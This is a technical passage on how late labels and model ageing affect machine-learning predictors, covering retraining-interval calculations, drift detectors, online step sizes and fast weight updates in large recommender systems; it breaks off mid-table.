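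| Stream | Task | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | where a photo was taken | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| CGLM | which landmark it shows | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Yearbook | male or female student | 5 | 20.5 | 34 |

On CLOC, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 11.7%, and half of that loss had occurred by a delay of ten steps. Ten steps cover only 1,280 photos, which arrive in a little over two hours at CLOC's average rate of 39 million photos in about eight years. The world's places can't have changed much in appearance in that time, so concept drift is unlikely to explain so steep a fall.

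A better explanation is the bursts of photos from the same place described in the previous section. By Hammoud and colleagues' figures, these help prediction across gaps of up to about 16,000 photos on CLOC but only about 256 on CGLM. If both studies kept the streams in the same order, every delay tested on CLOC is short enough for the bursts to help, while on CGLM even a delay of ten steps, or 640 photos, is too long. That fits the CGLM results, where nearly all the loss comes in the first ten steps. For an operator choosing between a delay of one month and two, the relevant part of the curve is therefore the flat end, where further delay adds little loss.

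On Yearbook, a delay of 100 steps is 34 years, about a third of the stream. The networks start untrained and can only guess until the first labels arrive. This accounts for part of the 34-point loss, but no operator would deploy an untrained model. The results from the period when men's hairstyles changed are more useful. Accuracy dipped and soon recovered with immediate labels, but dipped further with a three-year delay.

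Training with up to eight times as many steps per batch recovered only part of the accuracy lost to label delay. On CLOC with a delay of 100, the extra steps brought almost no improvement. On CGLM they kept helping but didn't recover all of the lost accuracy. With the least computation, delay hardly mattered on CGLM, presumably because a network that trains so little can't make much use of fresh labels. The effect of delay therefore depends partly on the model, and measuring it on a small test model may underestimate it for a larger one.

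### Delay compared with the speed of drift

A ten-day delay is harmless if the world changes over years and ruinous if it changes weekly. Awad and Sengar express this as a ratio:

ρ = Δ / W

Here Δ is the label delay and W is the length of the change from the old relation to the new one, both counted in examples. The experiments used artificial streams of 100,000 examples with one change in the middle. When the change took 10,000 examples, delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 gave Δ/W ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2, and performance fell as the ratio rose.

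Their own results suggest that W is the wrong yardstick, though. They applied the same three delays to streams where the change was instantaneous, so that W = 1 and the ratios were 10,000 times higher. Whether the change was abrupt or gradual made no clear difference to the loss. The time between changes is probably more informative. If the relation changes abruptly every T days, and the model makes g points more errors until labels from after the change arrive, then for delays shorter than T

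average cost of the delay ≈ (Δ / T) · g

With a ten-day delay and g = 6 points, a change every 100 days lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and a change every 20 days lowers it by 3. These figures leave out the time the model needs to learn once the labels arrive. If the delay is longer than T, the labels always describe a relation that no longer holds when they arrive, and training on them may do harm unless old relations come back.

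For slow, steady drift, the error added by late labels is roughly the rate of ageing times the delay. In the error matrix of the previous section, the models' error rose by two points a quarter as they aged, so labels that arrive a quarter late would add about two points.

Counting drift alarms is a poor substitute for either calculation. Awad and Sengar ran a drift detector on six real streams, then delayed the labels by up to 1% of each stream's length. They tested decision trees and other simple methods, not neural networks, and scored them by the geometric mean of recall across classes. Several methods lost more than half their score on forest-cover records, which had set off 45 alarms, but scores barely changed on insect-sensor records, which had set off 74. On the Electricity data, a delay of 0.1%, about a day, caused a sharp drop and longer delays added little, as one would expect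 where repeating the last label already works so well. Scores on a stream of card payments were flat, but the longest delay there was about 2,800 payments, which a large card issuer processes in far less time than a chargeback takes.

### Replaying a stream with true arrival times

The most reliable way to measure how much accuracy a particular predictor loses to late labels is to replay its past data, with each label arriving when it originally did.

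1. For each case, find the time of the prediction and the time when its label reached the training database. If a customer disputed a payment on day 8 and the bank loaded the dispute on day 12, the label belongs to day 12. Use each case's own delay, since an average would hide the way frauds and legitimate payments arrive at different times.

2. Rebuild the inputs as they stood at the moment of prediction. Sales figures and economic statistics often change after their first release, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for reconstructing the data as of each date, revisions included.

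3. Merge predictions and label arrivals into one timeline. When a case comes up, predict it with the current weights, save the prediction and put the case in a queue. When its label arrives, take it out of the queue and train on it. If updates take an hour to go live, add the hour.

4. Score the saved prediction. Awad and Sengar also recompute predictions while cases wait in the queue, and on their artificial streams the recomputed scores hardly varied with the delay, because the last one came just before the label. Such revisions help if a decision is still open, but for a payment that has already gone through they hide the cost.

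5. Repeat the replay with shorter and longer delays, and once with the model frozen. The difference between the real delay and a shorter one is what faster labels would be worth. For a forecast of H steps, don't go below H.

6. Choose the learning rate and other settings on an earlier stretch of the data with the same delays. Settings that work best with immediate labels may be too aggressive when the labels are old.

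7. Test for leaks. Scramble every label that arrives after some date and run the replay again with the same random seed. All predictions up to that date should come out identical.

Starting from a pretrained network can introduce a leak that this test won't catch, because the network's original training data may include the replayed period. A replay also can't supply labels that never existed. If a new loan model would have approved people whom the old one rejected, the history doesn't show whether they would have repaid, and scoring the new model only on the old model's approvals leaves these people out. A bank that has approved a random share of the applicants its model rejected can weight each of those cases by one divided by its chance of being approved this way. At a rate of 1%, each case stands for 100 rejected applicants.

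## Deciding when to retrain

A frozen model makes more mistakes as the data drifts, and those mistakes cost money. Retraining prevents some of them, but each new release costs money to train and check, and retraining too soon after the last release brings little improvement. If the model gets worse at a steady rate and both costs are known, a short calculation gives the retraining interval with the lowest total cost.

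### The square-root rule

Suppose a retrain costs c, including the time people spend checking the new model. Suppose also that staleness costs nothing on the day of release, and that its daily cost then grows by a each day. After t days the daily cost is a·t, and over an interval of T days these costs add up to aT²/2. Dividing everything by T gives the average:

cost per day = c/T + aT/2

Retraining less often lowers c/T and raises aT/2. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + a/2, is zero:

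T = √(2c/a)

With c = 2,000 euros and a = 10 euros, the best interval is √400 = 20 days. Retraining then costs 100 euros a day on average and staleness another 100, for a total of 200 euros a day.

An operator can calculate *a*, the amount that each day of model age adds to the daily cost of mistakes, from the error matrix. In the invented example, error rates rose by two percentage points per quarter of model age, or about 0.022 points a day. A model that makes 10,000 predictions a day would therefore make about 2.2 more daily mistakes for each day of age. If a mistake costs 4.50 euros, *a* is about 10 euros.

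These estimates don't need to be very accurate. Retraining every 10 days or every 40 days costs 250 euros a day, 25% more than the best schedule. An operator who estimates that a retrain costs 1,000 euros when it really costs 2,000 would retrain every 14 days and pay about 212 euros a day, 6% more than the best schedule.

Now suppose that labels take d days to arrive. With steady ageing, as explained earlier, this adds the rate of ageing times the delay to each day's cost:

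cost per day = c/T + aT/2 + ad

The extra term doesn't contain T, so the best interval is still 20 days. A ten-day label delay raises the total from 200 to 300 euros a day, and no retraining schedule can recover the extra 100. Cutting the label delay to four days would save 60 euros a day. Deployment latency adds to the cost in the same way.

All this assumes that decay is linear, which is often wrong. Suppose the daily cost rises by 10 euros a day for ten days and then stays at 100. Compared with keeping the old model, a retrain saves at most 500 euros, a quarter of its price, so the operator should never retrain. The square-root rule would still give an interval of 20 days. When decay isn't linear, a label delay can also change the best interval, lengthening it if the daily cost levels off with age and shortening it if the cost accelerates.

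After abrupt drift, a model's age is a poor guide to whether it needs retraining, because a model released a week before the drift may be just as outdated as one released three months before. If an earlier relation between inputs and targets returns, an old model can become more accurate again.

A more general rule works when the daily cost of staleness keeps rising as the model ages, but not linearly. The operator adds the price of one retrain to the total staleness cost since the last release, divides by the number of days since that release, and retrains once today's staleness cost reaches that average. In the linear example, this happens on day 20, when both figures are 200 euros.

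### Forecasting models that age slowly

If a model hardly ages, a is close to zero and the best interval is very long. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found something close to this in retail. A global model is a single predictor trained on all of a retailer's products. Zanotti tested ten kinds, five of them neural networks, on daily sales of Walmart products (28,298 series) and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. The schedules ranged from retraining every week to not retraining at all during a test year.

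The retraining schedule made little difference to point forecasts, which give a single number. Their accuracy stayed almost the same on the Walmart data and improved with less frequent retraining on the weekly data. For most models, the loss of accuracy from not retraining all year was under 5%. Forecast ranges, which shops use to decide how much spare stock to hold, were more sensitive to the schedule. On the Walmart data they got steadily worse as the retraining interval grew, by up to 5 or 6%. The differences weren't statistically significant for intervals of up to a month or two.

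Even with frozen weights, these models adjust their forecasts because they receive the latest sales as inputs. If a product starts selling faster, the forecast rises. That probably explains a good part of the result. Zanotti also assumes that neither data set contains significant drift, so a retailer can't use the finding to decide what to do after a sudden change in how people shop.

Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%, but for neural networks on the daily data the reduction levelled off at around half, no matter how rarely they were retrained. The measured time includes producing the forecasts, which the retailer must do however old the weights are, and forecasting probably takes up a larger share of the time for neural networks. In a cost estimate for a retailer about the size of Walmart, retraining monthly instead of weekly saved almost 75% for the other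 models but could save less than 30% for neural networks.

The average bill in that estimate fell from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to almost $250,000 with none. That saving is small for such a large retailer, and slightly worse forecast ranges could easily cost more in spoiled food and empty shelves. Zanotti recommends monthly retraining where ranges matter and longer intervals where only point forecasts do, which seems a reasonable starting point when demand is stable.

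### Retraining when an alarm goes off

Retraining on a fixed schedule leads to unnecessary retraining when the data is stable and can be weeks late after an abrupt change. The simplest alternative is an error threshold, where the operator retrains if the error rate on, say, the last 500 labelled cases exceeds a limit.

A lower limit catches real rises in error sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and 500 new labels arrive every day. With a limit of 13%, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every 80 days. Raising the limit to 14% reduces false alarms to about one every year and a half, but a real rise to 13% will usually go unnoticed. A fixed limit also triggers useless retraining in periods when the data is harder to predict, such as the third quarter in the error matrix.

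ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a drift detector that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. It needs no fixed window length:

1. When a label arrives, ADWIN adds a 1 to its window if the prediction was wrong and a 0 if it was right.
2. It considers the ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the two error rates at each split.
3. If the difference at any split exceeds a limit, it reports drift and discards the oldest records until no split exceeds the limit.
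4. Otherwise it keeps all the records, so the window grows for as long as the error rate is stable.

In the simplest version, the limit is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records in the older and newer parts, n is their sum, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at any one step. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the window holds 5,000 records with a 10% error rate when the rate jumps to 20%. After 200 new records the limit is about 18 percentage points, so the 10-point rise doesn't trigger the alarm until about 750 new records have arrived. Common software uses a tighter limit that requires fewer records, but the wait can still be long. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a month needs about three weeks to make 750, plus the two years it waits for the labels.

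ADWIN reacts to any change in the error rate, including an improvement, so an operator should check whether the error rose or fell before retraining. It also doesn't account for the cost of retraining.

An operator who can buy faster labels can base the alarm on the upper bound that Lamaakal and colleagues compute from a random sample. While the bound stays below a limit, their system allows only lightweight corrections, such as recalibrating the predicted probabilities. Above the limit, it stops using the model's predictions, hands cases to people or another fallback, and then rolls back or retrains the model. A cooldown period keeps retrains from happening too close together.

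Having too few labels can trigger the fallback even when the model is probably fine. Suppose the limit is 15% and the sample has an error rate of 8%. With 200 labels, the bound for a single check is 16.7%, which triggers the fallback. With 400 labels, the bound falls to 14.1% and the model passes. In tests on tissue images, pictures in different styles and an artificial stream, the full system almost never kept predicting while its error was above the limit.

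Some detectors need no labels at all. In their study of Android malware, Berruz Chungata and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the samples in one batch. They then compared the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it with the ratio in the next batch. If it changed by more than a set amount, they retrained both the classifier and the detector. Averaged over 20 pairs of malware families, small neural networks gave these results:

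| Schedule | Accuracy | Retrains saved |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 82.5% | all |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Retrained on an alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |

The alarm avoided almost two thirds of the retrains, with a loss of 1.8 points. But Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose the detector's settings on the same data used to report its results, and the labels for retraining were available immediately. They also compared the alarm only with retraining on every batch. Retraining on every third batch would have avoided about as many retrains, and without that comparison it's unclear whether the detector's timing helped or retraining on every batch was excessive.

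Delays make alarms even less useful. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, forbids online updating because its security policies require manual checks before models learn from live data. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied the bank's system for accepting or refusing transactions, using 1.09 million records from 5.6 years. Labels take about ten days to arrive and deployment takes 28, so in their tests a retrained model goes live 38 days after the alarm that prompted it. The old model handles about 20,000 transactions in the meantime. Detectors that monitor the model's errors also pause until the new model is in service, so they would miss another change meanwhile.

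Simonetto and colleagues compared 16 schedules, some based on calendars and others on detectors. They counted retrains instead of computing time because putting a model into production costs the bank far more than training it. Ignoring the delays overstated the detectors' ability to limit the damage from drift by up to 39.86%.

The bank's data also show that ageing isn't always linear. Simonetto and colleagues built a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as a stand-in for the real system. They scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Without retraining, the score rose from 0.56 to a high of 0.61, then fell to 0.54 by the end. An operator who fitted a straight line to the early scores would have concluded that the model improved with age.

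### Weighing each retrain against its cost

In the linear example, staleness has cost 2,000 euros by day 20, the same as the price of a retrain. The two amounts are equal because T = √(2c/a) implies aT²/2 = c. An operator could therefore keep a running total of the cost of staleness since the last release and retrain when it reaches c.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) develops a similar idea in a method called CARA. One version retrains when the running total of staleness costs passes a limit, another when the current staleness cost passes a limit, and a third at regular intervals. CARA chooses the limit or interval that would have had the lowest total cost on past data.

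Its estimate of staleness takes into account which cases the model has to predict. Suppose an estate agent uses a model to predict house prices, and its customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, retraining gains the agent very little. For each new case q that needs a prediction, CARA therefore computes

ψ(q) = average over labelled cases x of [ similarity(q, x) · loss on x ]

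so that mistakes on similar cases count most. It adds these up over all the new cases, once using the latest labelled data and once using the data that the model trained on. The difference is the staleness cost. This subtraction prevents a retrain when customers merely start asking about houses that were always hard to price.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA with random forests on three real data sets and compared its costs with those of an oracle, the schedule with the lowest cost given full knowledge of the future. On the Electricity data, averaged over a range of retraining costs, the CARA version that limits current staleness cost 8% more than the oracle. Never retraining cost 17% more than the oracle, and ADWIN cost 286% more because it retrained 20 times, compared with the oracle's two or three. The CARA version that retrains on a regular schedule cost 64% more than the oracle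 on Electricity, but it was the best of the three versions on airline delays, costing 5% more than the oracle.

These comparisons favour CARA somewhat, because they calculate costs with the same similarity formula that CARA minimises instead of counting actual mistakes. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also state in their abstract that CARA is more accurate than the drift detectors. That is true where retraining is cheap, but on average ADWIN was more accurate than every version of CARA on all three data sets. On forest-cover records, ADWIN was right 80% of the time, against 70% for the best version of CARA. CARA saves money by accepting more mistakes when retraining is expensive, which is sensible only if the operator has estimated the cost of those mistakes correctly.

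Regol and colleagues forecast the errors instead. Their cost function for a schedule over T periods is

C = eN · ( α·R + pe_{r(1),1} + … + pe_{r(T),T} ), with α = c / (eN)

Here e is the cost of one mistake, N the number of predictions per period and R the number of retrains. The model serving in period t was trained in period r(t), so each pe is an entry of the error matrix. The ratio α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. With 2,000 predictions per period, a retrain costs as much as 1,800 mistakes when α = 0.9 and as much as 200 when α = 0.1.

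The future entries of the matrix are unknown, so Regol and colleagues fit a linear regression to the known ones. It predicts a model's error from the period of its training data, the period it will serve in, the gap between them, and how far the average inputs have recently moved. Each forecast is a probability distribution. By adding these up, the method gets a distribution for the total remaining cost if the operator retrains now, and another if the operator keeps the old model. It retrains if

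95% quantile of the cost with a retrain < 95% quantile of the cost without one

The 95% quantile is the value that the cost has a 95% chance of staying below. Suppose keeping the old model has a median cost of 0.50 and a 95% quantile of 0.66, while retraining has a median of 0.55 and a 95% quantile of 0.63. The medians favour keeping the old model, but the rule favours retraining because retraining has the lower 95% quantile. Using the median instead changed the average cost by less than 5% on each of the six data sets where this was tried, probably because the regression gives every forecast the same variance.

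They tested the method on Electricity with seven past periods to learn from and eight in which to make decisions. The predictor was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The costs below are in units of eN:

| Method | Retrains at α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost | Retrains at α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |
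| CARA, limit on current staleness | 0 | 65% | 2.78 | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 |
| CARA, regular intervals | 1.0 | 69% | 3.34 | 1.0 | 69% | 2.54 |
| Oracle | 0 | 66% | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |

When the retraining cost was low, the forecasts clearly helped, although the method still retrained less than half as often as the oracle. ADWIN behaved the same at both costs because it does not use them.

The results for high retraining costs are harder to interpret. CARA and the oracle never retrained, so they kept the same model and should have had the same cost, but their costs differ by 0.10, presumably because the averages come from different trials. The new method beats CARA by only 0.09, too little to mean much. On the full Electricity data, repeating the last label is more accurate than even the oracle's model was when the retraining cost was low, and it needs no retraining.

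Only one test used neural networks, and its data were wildlife photos. Averaged over α from 0 to 1, the method's cost in that test was about 18% lower than that of the next-best method, ADWIN, but Regol and colleagues ran only three trials. In all of these experiments, a retrained model starts serving in the same period that its latest training data came from, so label delay and deployment latency are left out. On the other hand, the method tolerates a badly estimated α. On the one data set where they checked, only a large error in α raised the total cost by more than 1%.

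### A bound that rules out too much

Regol and colleagues also offer a quick check of whether to consider retraining at all. Let L be the most that the error in any period can change when the model is replaced by one trained a single period later. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the best number of retrains, r*, satisfies

r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

and that an operator shouldn't retrain if the right-hand side is below 1.

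This fails in a simple case. Suppose there is a single period (T = 1), with α = 0.01 and L = 0.5, and the old model gets 60% of cases wrong while a retrained one gets 10% wrong. Keeping the old model gives a total loss of 0.60, and retraining gives 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, so retraining is better. But the bound is 1 − √0.02, or about 0.86, which would rule out retraining.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof in Appendix A.4. The preceding lemma shows that going from r retrains to r + 1 reduces the total error by at most L(T − r)². Another retrain is therefore not worthwhile once L(T − r)² < α, that is, once r > T − √(α/L). The proof reverses this inequality and concludes that r* must be smaller.

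The lemma does support a weaker bound. If r* is the best number, the last of those retrains must have been worth its price, so α ≤ L(T − r* + 1)², and

r* ≤ T + 1 − √(α/L)

In the counterexample, the corrected bound is 1.86, which correctly allows one retrain. The bound rules out all retraining only if α is greater than L·T². With eight periods and L = 0.05, α would have to exceed 3.2, so a retrain would have to cost more than getting every prediction wrong for three periods. Few operators will face such a high cost, so the bound has little practical use. The forecasting method doesn't depend on the proposition, so its results are unaffected.

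### Keeping within a fixed budget

Some operators have a fixed allowance of computing time or battery power instead of a price per retrain. For them, *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) provides a rule for deciding at every time step whether to update the model. Each update is a single gradient step on recent data, much smaller than a full retrain.

The rule keeps a running record of overspending, Q, which starts at zero. If an update costs λ and the budget allows λ̄ per time step on average, then after each step

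Q becomes max(0, Q + λ − λ̄) with an update, and max(0, Q − λ̄) without one

The system makes an update only if

V · G > λQ + ½(λ² − 2λ̄λ)

where G is the estimated benefit of updating, based on the model's recent losses, and V is a weight that the operator sets. A higher V favours accuracy over keeping strictly to the budget.

Suppose each update uses 1 unit of resources and the budget allows 0.1 units per step, or one update every ten steps. Q starts at zero, and V·G must exceed 0.4 to trigger an update. An update raises Q to 0.9, so V·G must exceed 1.3 to trigger another one immediately. Without further updates, Q falls back to zero over the next nine steps. The system can therefore respond to abrupt drift with several updates in a row, then update less often while Q falls. Total resource use never exceeds the cumulative allowance by more than the current value of Q.

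Piaseczny and colleagues report higher accuracy with their rule than with four other update policies on three image collections and one set of reviews, under several simulated patterns of drift. They aim only for accuracy on current data and don't recommend the method for drift that recurs in cycles, since the updates do nothing to preserve relations the model learned earlier. The rule also needs the model's loss at every time step, so it works as designed only when labels arrive almost at once. With a ten-day label delay, it would decide whether to update the model today based on the loss from ten days ago.

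## Setting up online updates

An operator who updates a network online no longer has to decide when to retrain, but must choose several other settings. The most important is how far each new label should move the weights.

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (Read, 2018) argues for updating a model in small, continual gradient steps. As data drifts, the relation between inputs and labels usually resembles what it was a moment earlier, so a model that adjusts its weights keeps what it has learned that still holds. Popular decision-tree methods instead discard part of the model when a drift detector fires, then regrow it from new data. The argument is weaker after a sudden and complete change, when little of the old model is worth keeping. Read also assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction.

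### Step size

The simplest possible predictor has one weight, w, and predicts that value for every case. Suppose the true mean rises by D at every step, and each label y is the mean plus random noise with variance s². With the loss ½(y − w)², a gradient step of size h is

w becomes w + h·(y − w)

Each step adds some of the label's noise to w. If the mean were constant, the variance V of w would settle where V = (1 − h)²V + h²s². This gives V = h·s²/(2 − h), or about h·s²/2 when h is small, so a smaller step makes the prediction steadier.

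But a smaller step also makes w trail further behind. Each update closes a fraction h of the gap between w and the mean, and the drift adds D to it, so the gap settles at D/h. If labels arrive d steps late, w is chasing the place where the mean was d steps ago, and the gap grows by another D·d. Squaring the gap and adding the variance gives

error ≈ h·s²/2 + D²·(1/h + d)²

This is the average squared distance between w and the true mean. Label noise adds further error that no predictor can remove.

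Take s² = 1 and D = 0.01, so that the mean needs 100 steps to move by one standard deviation of the noise. Without a delay, the error is lowest where h³ = 4D²/s², at a step size of about 0.074. Half that step size raises the error from 0.055 to 0.092, and double raises it to 0.078, so a step that is somewhat too large does less harm here than one that is too small. With a delay, the best step is larger:

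| Label delay d | Best step size | Error at the best step size | Error if h stays at 0.074 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.150 |

With a label delay of d = 20, the mean moves 0.2 before each label arrives. This adds D²d² = 0.04 to the error, whatever the step size. Retuning the step size lowers the error only from 0.150 to 0.140, while halving the delay lowers it to 0.090.

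Late labels make the best step size larger only because this mean always drifts in the same direction. If it moved at random, with independent moves of variance q, the error would be about h·s²/2 + q/(2h) + q·d. The delay d appears only in the last term, which doesn't include the step size h, so the best step size doesn't depend on the delay. If the mean keeps returning to a fixed level, late labels make the best step size smaller, because part of the deviation they reflect has disappeared by the time they arrive.

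When a label arrives, the operator should also compute the gradient with the current weights, not use one saved from the time of the prediction. With saved gradients and d = 20, w swings more and more widely if h exceeds about 0.077, because another 20 predictions repeat the same error before the first correction takes effect, and each later triggers its own correction.

### What carries over to a network

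Networks have the same trade-off between lag and noise, and late labels reduce their accuracy by an amount that no learning rate can recover. But the numbers don't apply to networks. In a direction where the loss has curvature c, each update with learning rate η closes a fraction η·c of the gap, so one learning rate may be too large for some combinations of weights and too small for others. Weights specific to a rarely played song are updated only when somebody plays it. Many networks also use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's step according to its past gradients.

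Unlike a single weight, a network can also forget what it learned about one kind of case while training on another, so a learning rate that suits the most common kind may be too high for the others. The practical way to choose a rate is to replay past data with the true label delays, as described earlier, at several rates about a factor of three apart.

### What regret theory proves

For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, mathematicians can guarantee how well online gradient steps follow a moving target. They measure dynamic regret, which the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines by comparing the learner with a sequence of settings u_1, …, u_T rather than a single fixed one:

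dynamic regret = total loss of the learner − total loss of u_1, …, u_T

The guarantee depends on the path length P, which is the total distance that these settings move, plus one. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) restates a standard bound for gradient descent:

dynamic regret ≤ 5R²P/(2η) + ηTG²/2

Here R is the largest distance between two allowed settings (at least 1) and G is the largest possible gradient. As in the one-weight formula, a larger step η shrinks the drift term and raises the other term. The best η gives a bound of R·G·√(5PT), or R·G·√(5P/T) per step. If the target slows down over time, the loss per step approaches that of the moving target, but if it keeps moving at the same speed, P grows in proportion to T and the bound per step never shrinks. *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (2016) proves that when gradients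 are noisy, no method can guarantee a bound that grows more slowly than √(PT).

Delay on its own is less serious. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Quanrud and Khashabi that regret against a fixed target grows in proportion to √(T + total delay). If every label is d steps late, that is √(T(1 + d)), and the average regret per step still falls to zero. A learner with late labels therefore eventually catches up with a fixed target. This matches the one-weight formula, where d matters only when D isn't zero.

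*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) covers drift and late labels together. Its method penalizes changes to the weights, and the penalty grows with the number of labels outstanding. The weights therefore change less when labels are late. This is the opposite of the advice for steady drift, because the guarantee must also hold when drift reverses direction. None of these bounds applies directly to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

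### Batch size

An operator can collect five labels, average their gradients and take one step. Averaging cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth, so the step size can be five times as large. In the one-weight example without a delay, this raises the error by only about 13%. If the operator leaves the step size at 0.074 instead, each label moves the weight only a fifth as far, and the error rises to 0.47, more than eight times what it was with one step per label.

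Batches are often necessary on a busy stream, because a graphics processor handles 64 examples in little more time than one. On a slow stream, 64 labels may take days to arrive, so it makes more sense to fill the batch with older examples. Batches can also miss rare outcomes. If 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, as in the IEEE-CIS data, about one in ten batches of 64 contains no fraud, and updating on such a batch only lowers the network's estimates of fraud.

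### Getting new weights into service

A network usually trains on one machine and serves users from a copy on another. Sending weights across every U steps makes the serving copy about U/2 steps older on average, which adds to d in the formula. Operators therefore gain little by sending weights much more often than labels arrive.

The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for Yandex's music service that publishes new weights every 10 minutes. The median time from a listener's action to a served model that has learned from it is 45 minutes, and for 1% of actions it is over an hour. The system waits at least 15 minutes to group actions into a listening session, and processing, queues, training and uploads take up much of the rest. The serving machines also fetch new weights only every 10 minutes. If the publishing and fetching schedules are independent, waiting for both adds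 10 minutes on average, so running each every minute would save about nine of the 45 minutes. Part of the training target is even older, because the network learns to copy the rankings of a larger "teacher" network that Yandex refreshes once a day.

*CS3* (2026) describes another working recommender, whose updating cycle usually finishes within an hour and often takes about 30 minutes.

Meta reports much shorter delays for Instagram Reels, measured from the training step. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends new embeddings to an early ranking stage every 15 seconds. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item or a user inside a network. In 99% of cases, a video's new embedding is in service within about 21 seconds, compared with around five minutes before. The 21 seconds don't include the wait for viewers' reactions, but many of these embeddings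 need none because the network computes them from the video's own features.

Views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled when Meta sped up its updates, but Meta also enlarged its store of embeddings by half and began scoring videos that the old system had skipped. The old store had held only 10–20% of videos from the last 15 minutes, so a good part of the gain probably came from scoring new videos at all.

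The old Instagram system streamed fresh embeddings every few minutes, but an hourly copy of the whole model then overwrote them with older ones. Other operators could easily make the same mistake. When two update paths write to the same weights, each value needs a timestamp so that the slower path can't overwrite newer values.

Frequent publishing takes bandwidth. *WeiPS* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2020) found that at the social network Weibo, at least 90% of the parameter updates within ten seconds were repeat updates to the same parameters, so sending only the latest values every ten seconds removes most of the traffic.

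Updates can also slow the service. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes a recommender that handles up to 60,000 requests per second. Its earlier update method rebuilt the serving program and pushed it straight to the machines in use, which doubled or tripled the response time of the slowest 1% of requests. The current system prepares and checks the new version separately, then switches to it in one step. With this method, the slowest 1% of requests stayed under 80 milliseconds throughout a day of varying traffic.

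An operator can publish new weights whenever they have changed enough, instead of at a fixed interval. The rule should count all change since the last release, because slow drift may never produce a large change in any single step. In a simulation of eight devices over 600 rounds, *Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026) compared two cumulative rules with one that didn't accumulate changes. The cumulative rules sent new weights 74 and 84 times on average, compared with 28 for the other rule, but their total cost was lower because the devices made fewer serious errors.

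### LiveUpdate: training on the serving machines

The largest recommendation networks are hard to publish quickly because of their embedding tables, which have a row of numbers for each user and item. The table of the video app Kuaishou takes up more than 200 terabytes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that over 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. For a 200-terabyte table that would be 20 terabytes, which take

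20 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes, over a 100-gigabit connection. The next set of changes is ready long before the last one has arrived. Copying the whole table takes over four hours. These figures assume a single connection, and a company with many parallel links between its training and serving machines could do better.

One existing remedy, QuickUpdate, sends only the 5 or 10% of parameters with the largest gradients. Even 5% of a 200-terabyte table takes around 14 minutes to send, and QuickUpdate may never send some small but important changes.

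Yu and colleagues' system, LiveUpdate, avoids most of the copying by training on the serving machines, whose main processors are at most about 20% busy at ByteDance. It leaves the big table W frozen and learns a small correction:

embedding of item i = W[i] + A[i]·B

Suppose each row of W has 16 numbers. A[i] might have only three, and B is a 3 × 16 grid that all items share. Updating a million items then means learning about 3 million numbers instead of 16 million. This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models by training fewer parameters. It works if most changes to the embeddings point in a few shared directions. In the Criteo advertising dataset, three to six directions out of 16 captured 80% of the variation in the gradients.

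LiveUpdate keeps adjusting the number of directions to meet that 80% target. It also stores corrections only for items that change often, since the busiest 10% of rows account for 93.8% of lookups. Together these measures limit the extra memory to about 2% of the table's size.

The machines train on examples from the last ten minutes and regularly exchange their rows of A. If two machines have changed the same row, they keep only the change from the machine with the higher number. At first, training alongside serving more than doubled the response time of the slowest 1% of requests. Giving training and serving separate processor cores, and letting the trainer reuse embeddings the server had already fetched, removed nearly all of this slowdown.

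LiveUpdate updates the model on three timescales because the local corrections drift away from what full training would have produced. Within each hour, the serving machines make these corrections as low-rank updates. Every hour, they receive a full set of weights from the training machines. Over days or weeks, the operator can retrain the whole model, for example to change its design.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods with an update every ten minutes, averaging the results over an hour. They scored them by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. The differences below are in percent, relative to sending every changed parameter:

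| Method | Avazu (ads) | Criteo (ads) | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19 | −2.24 | −1.29 |
| QuickUpdate, top 10% | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
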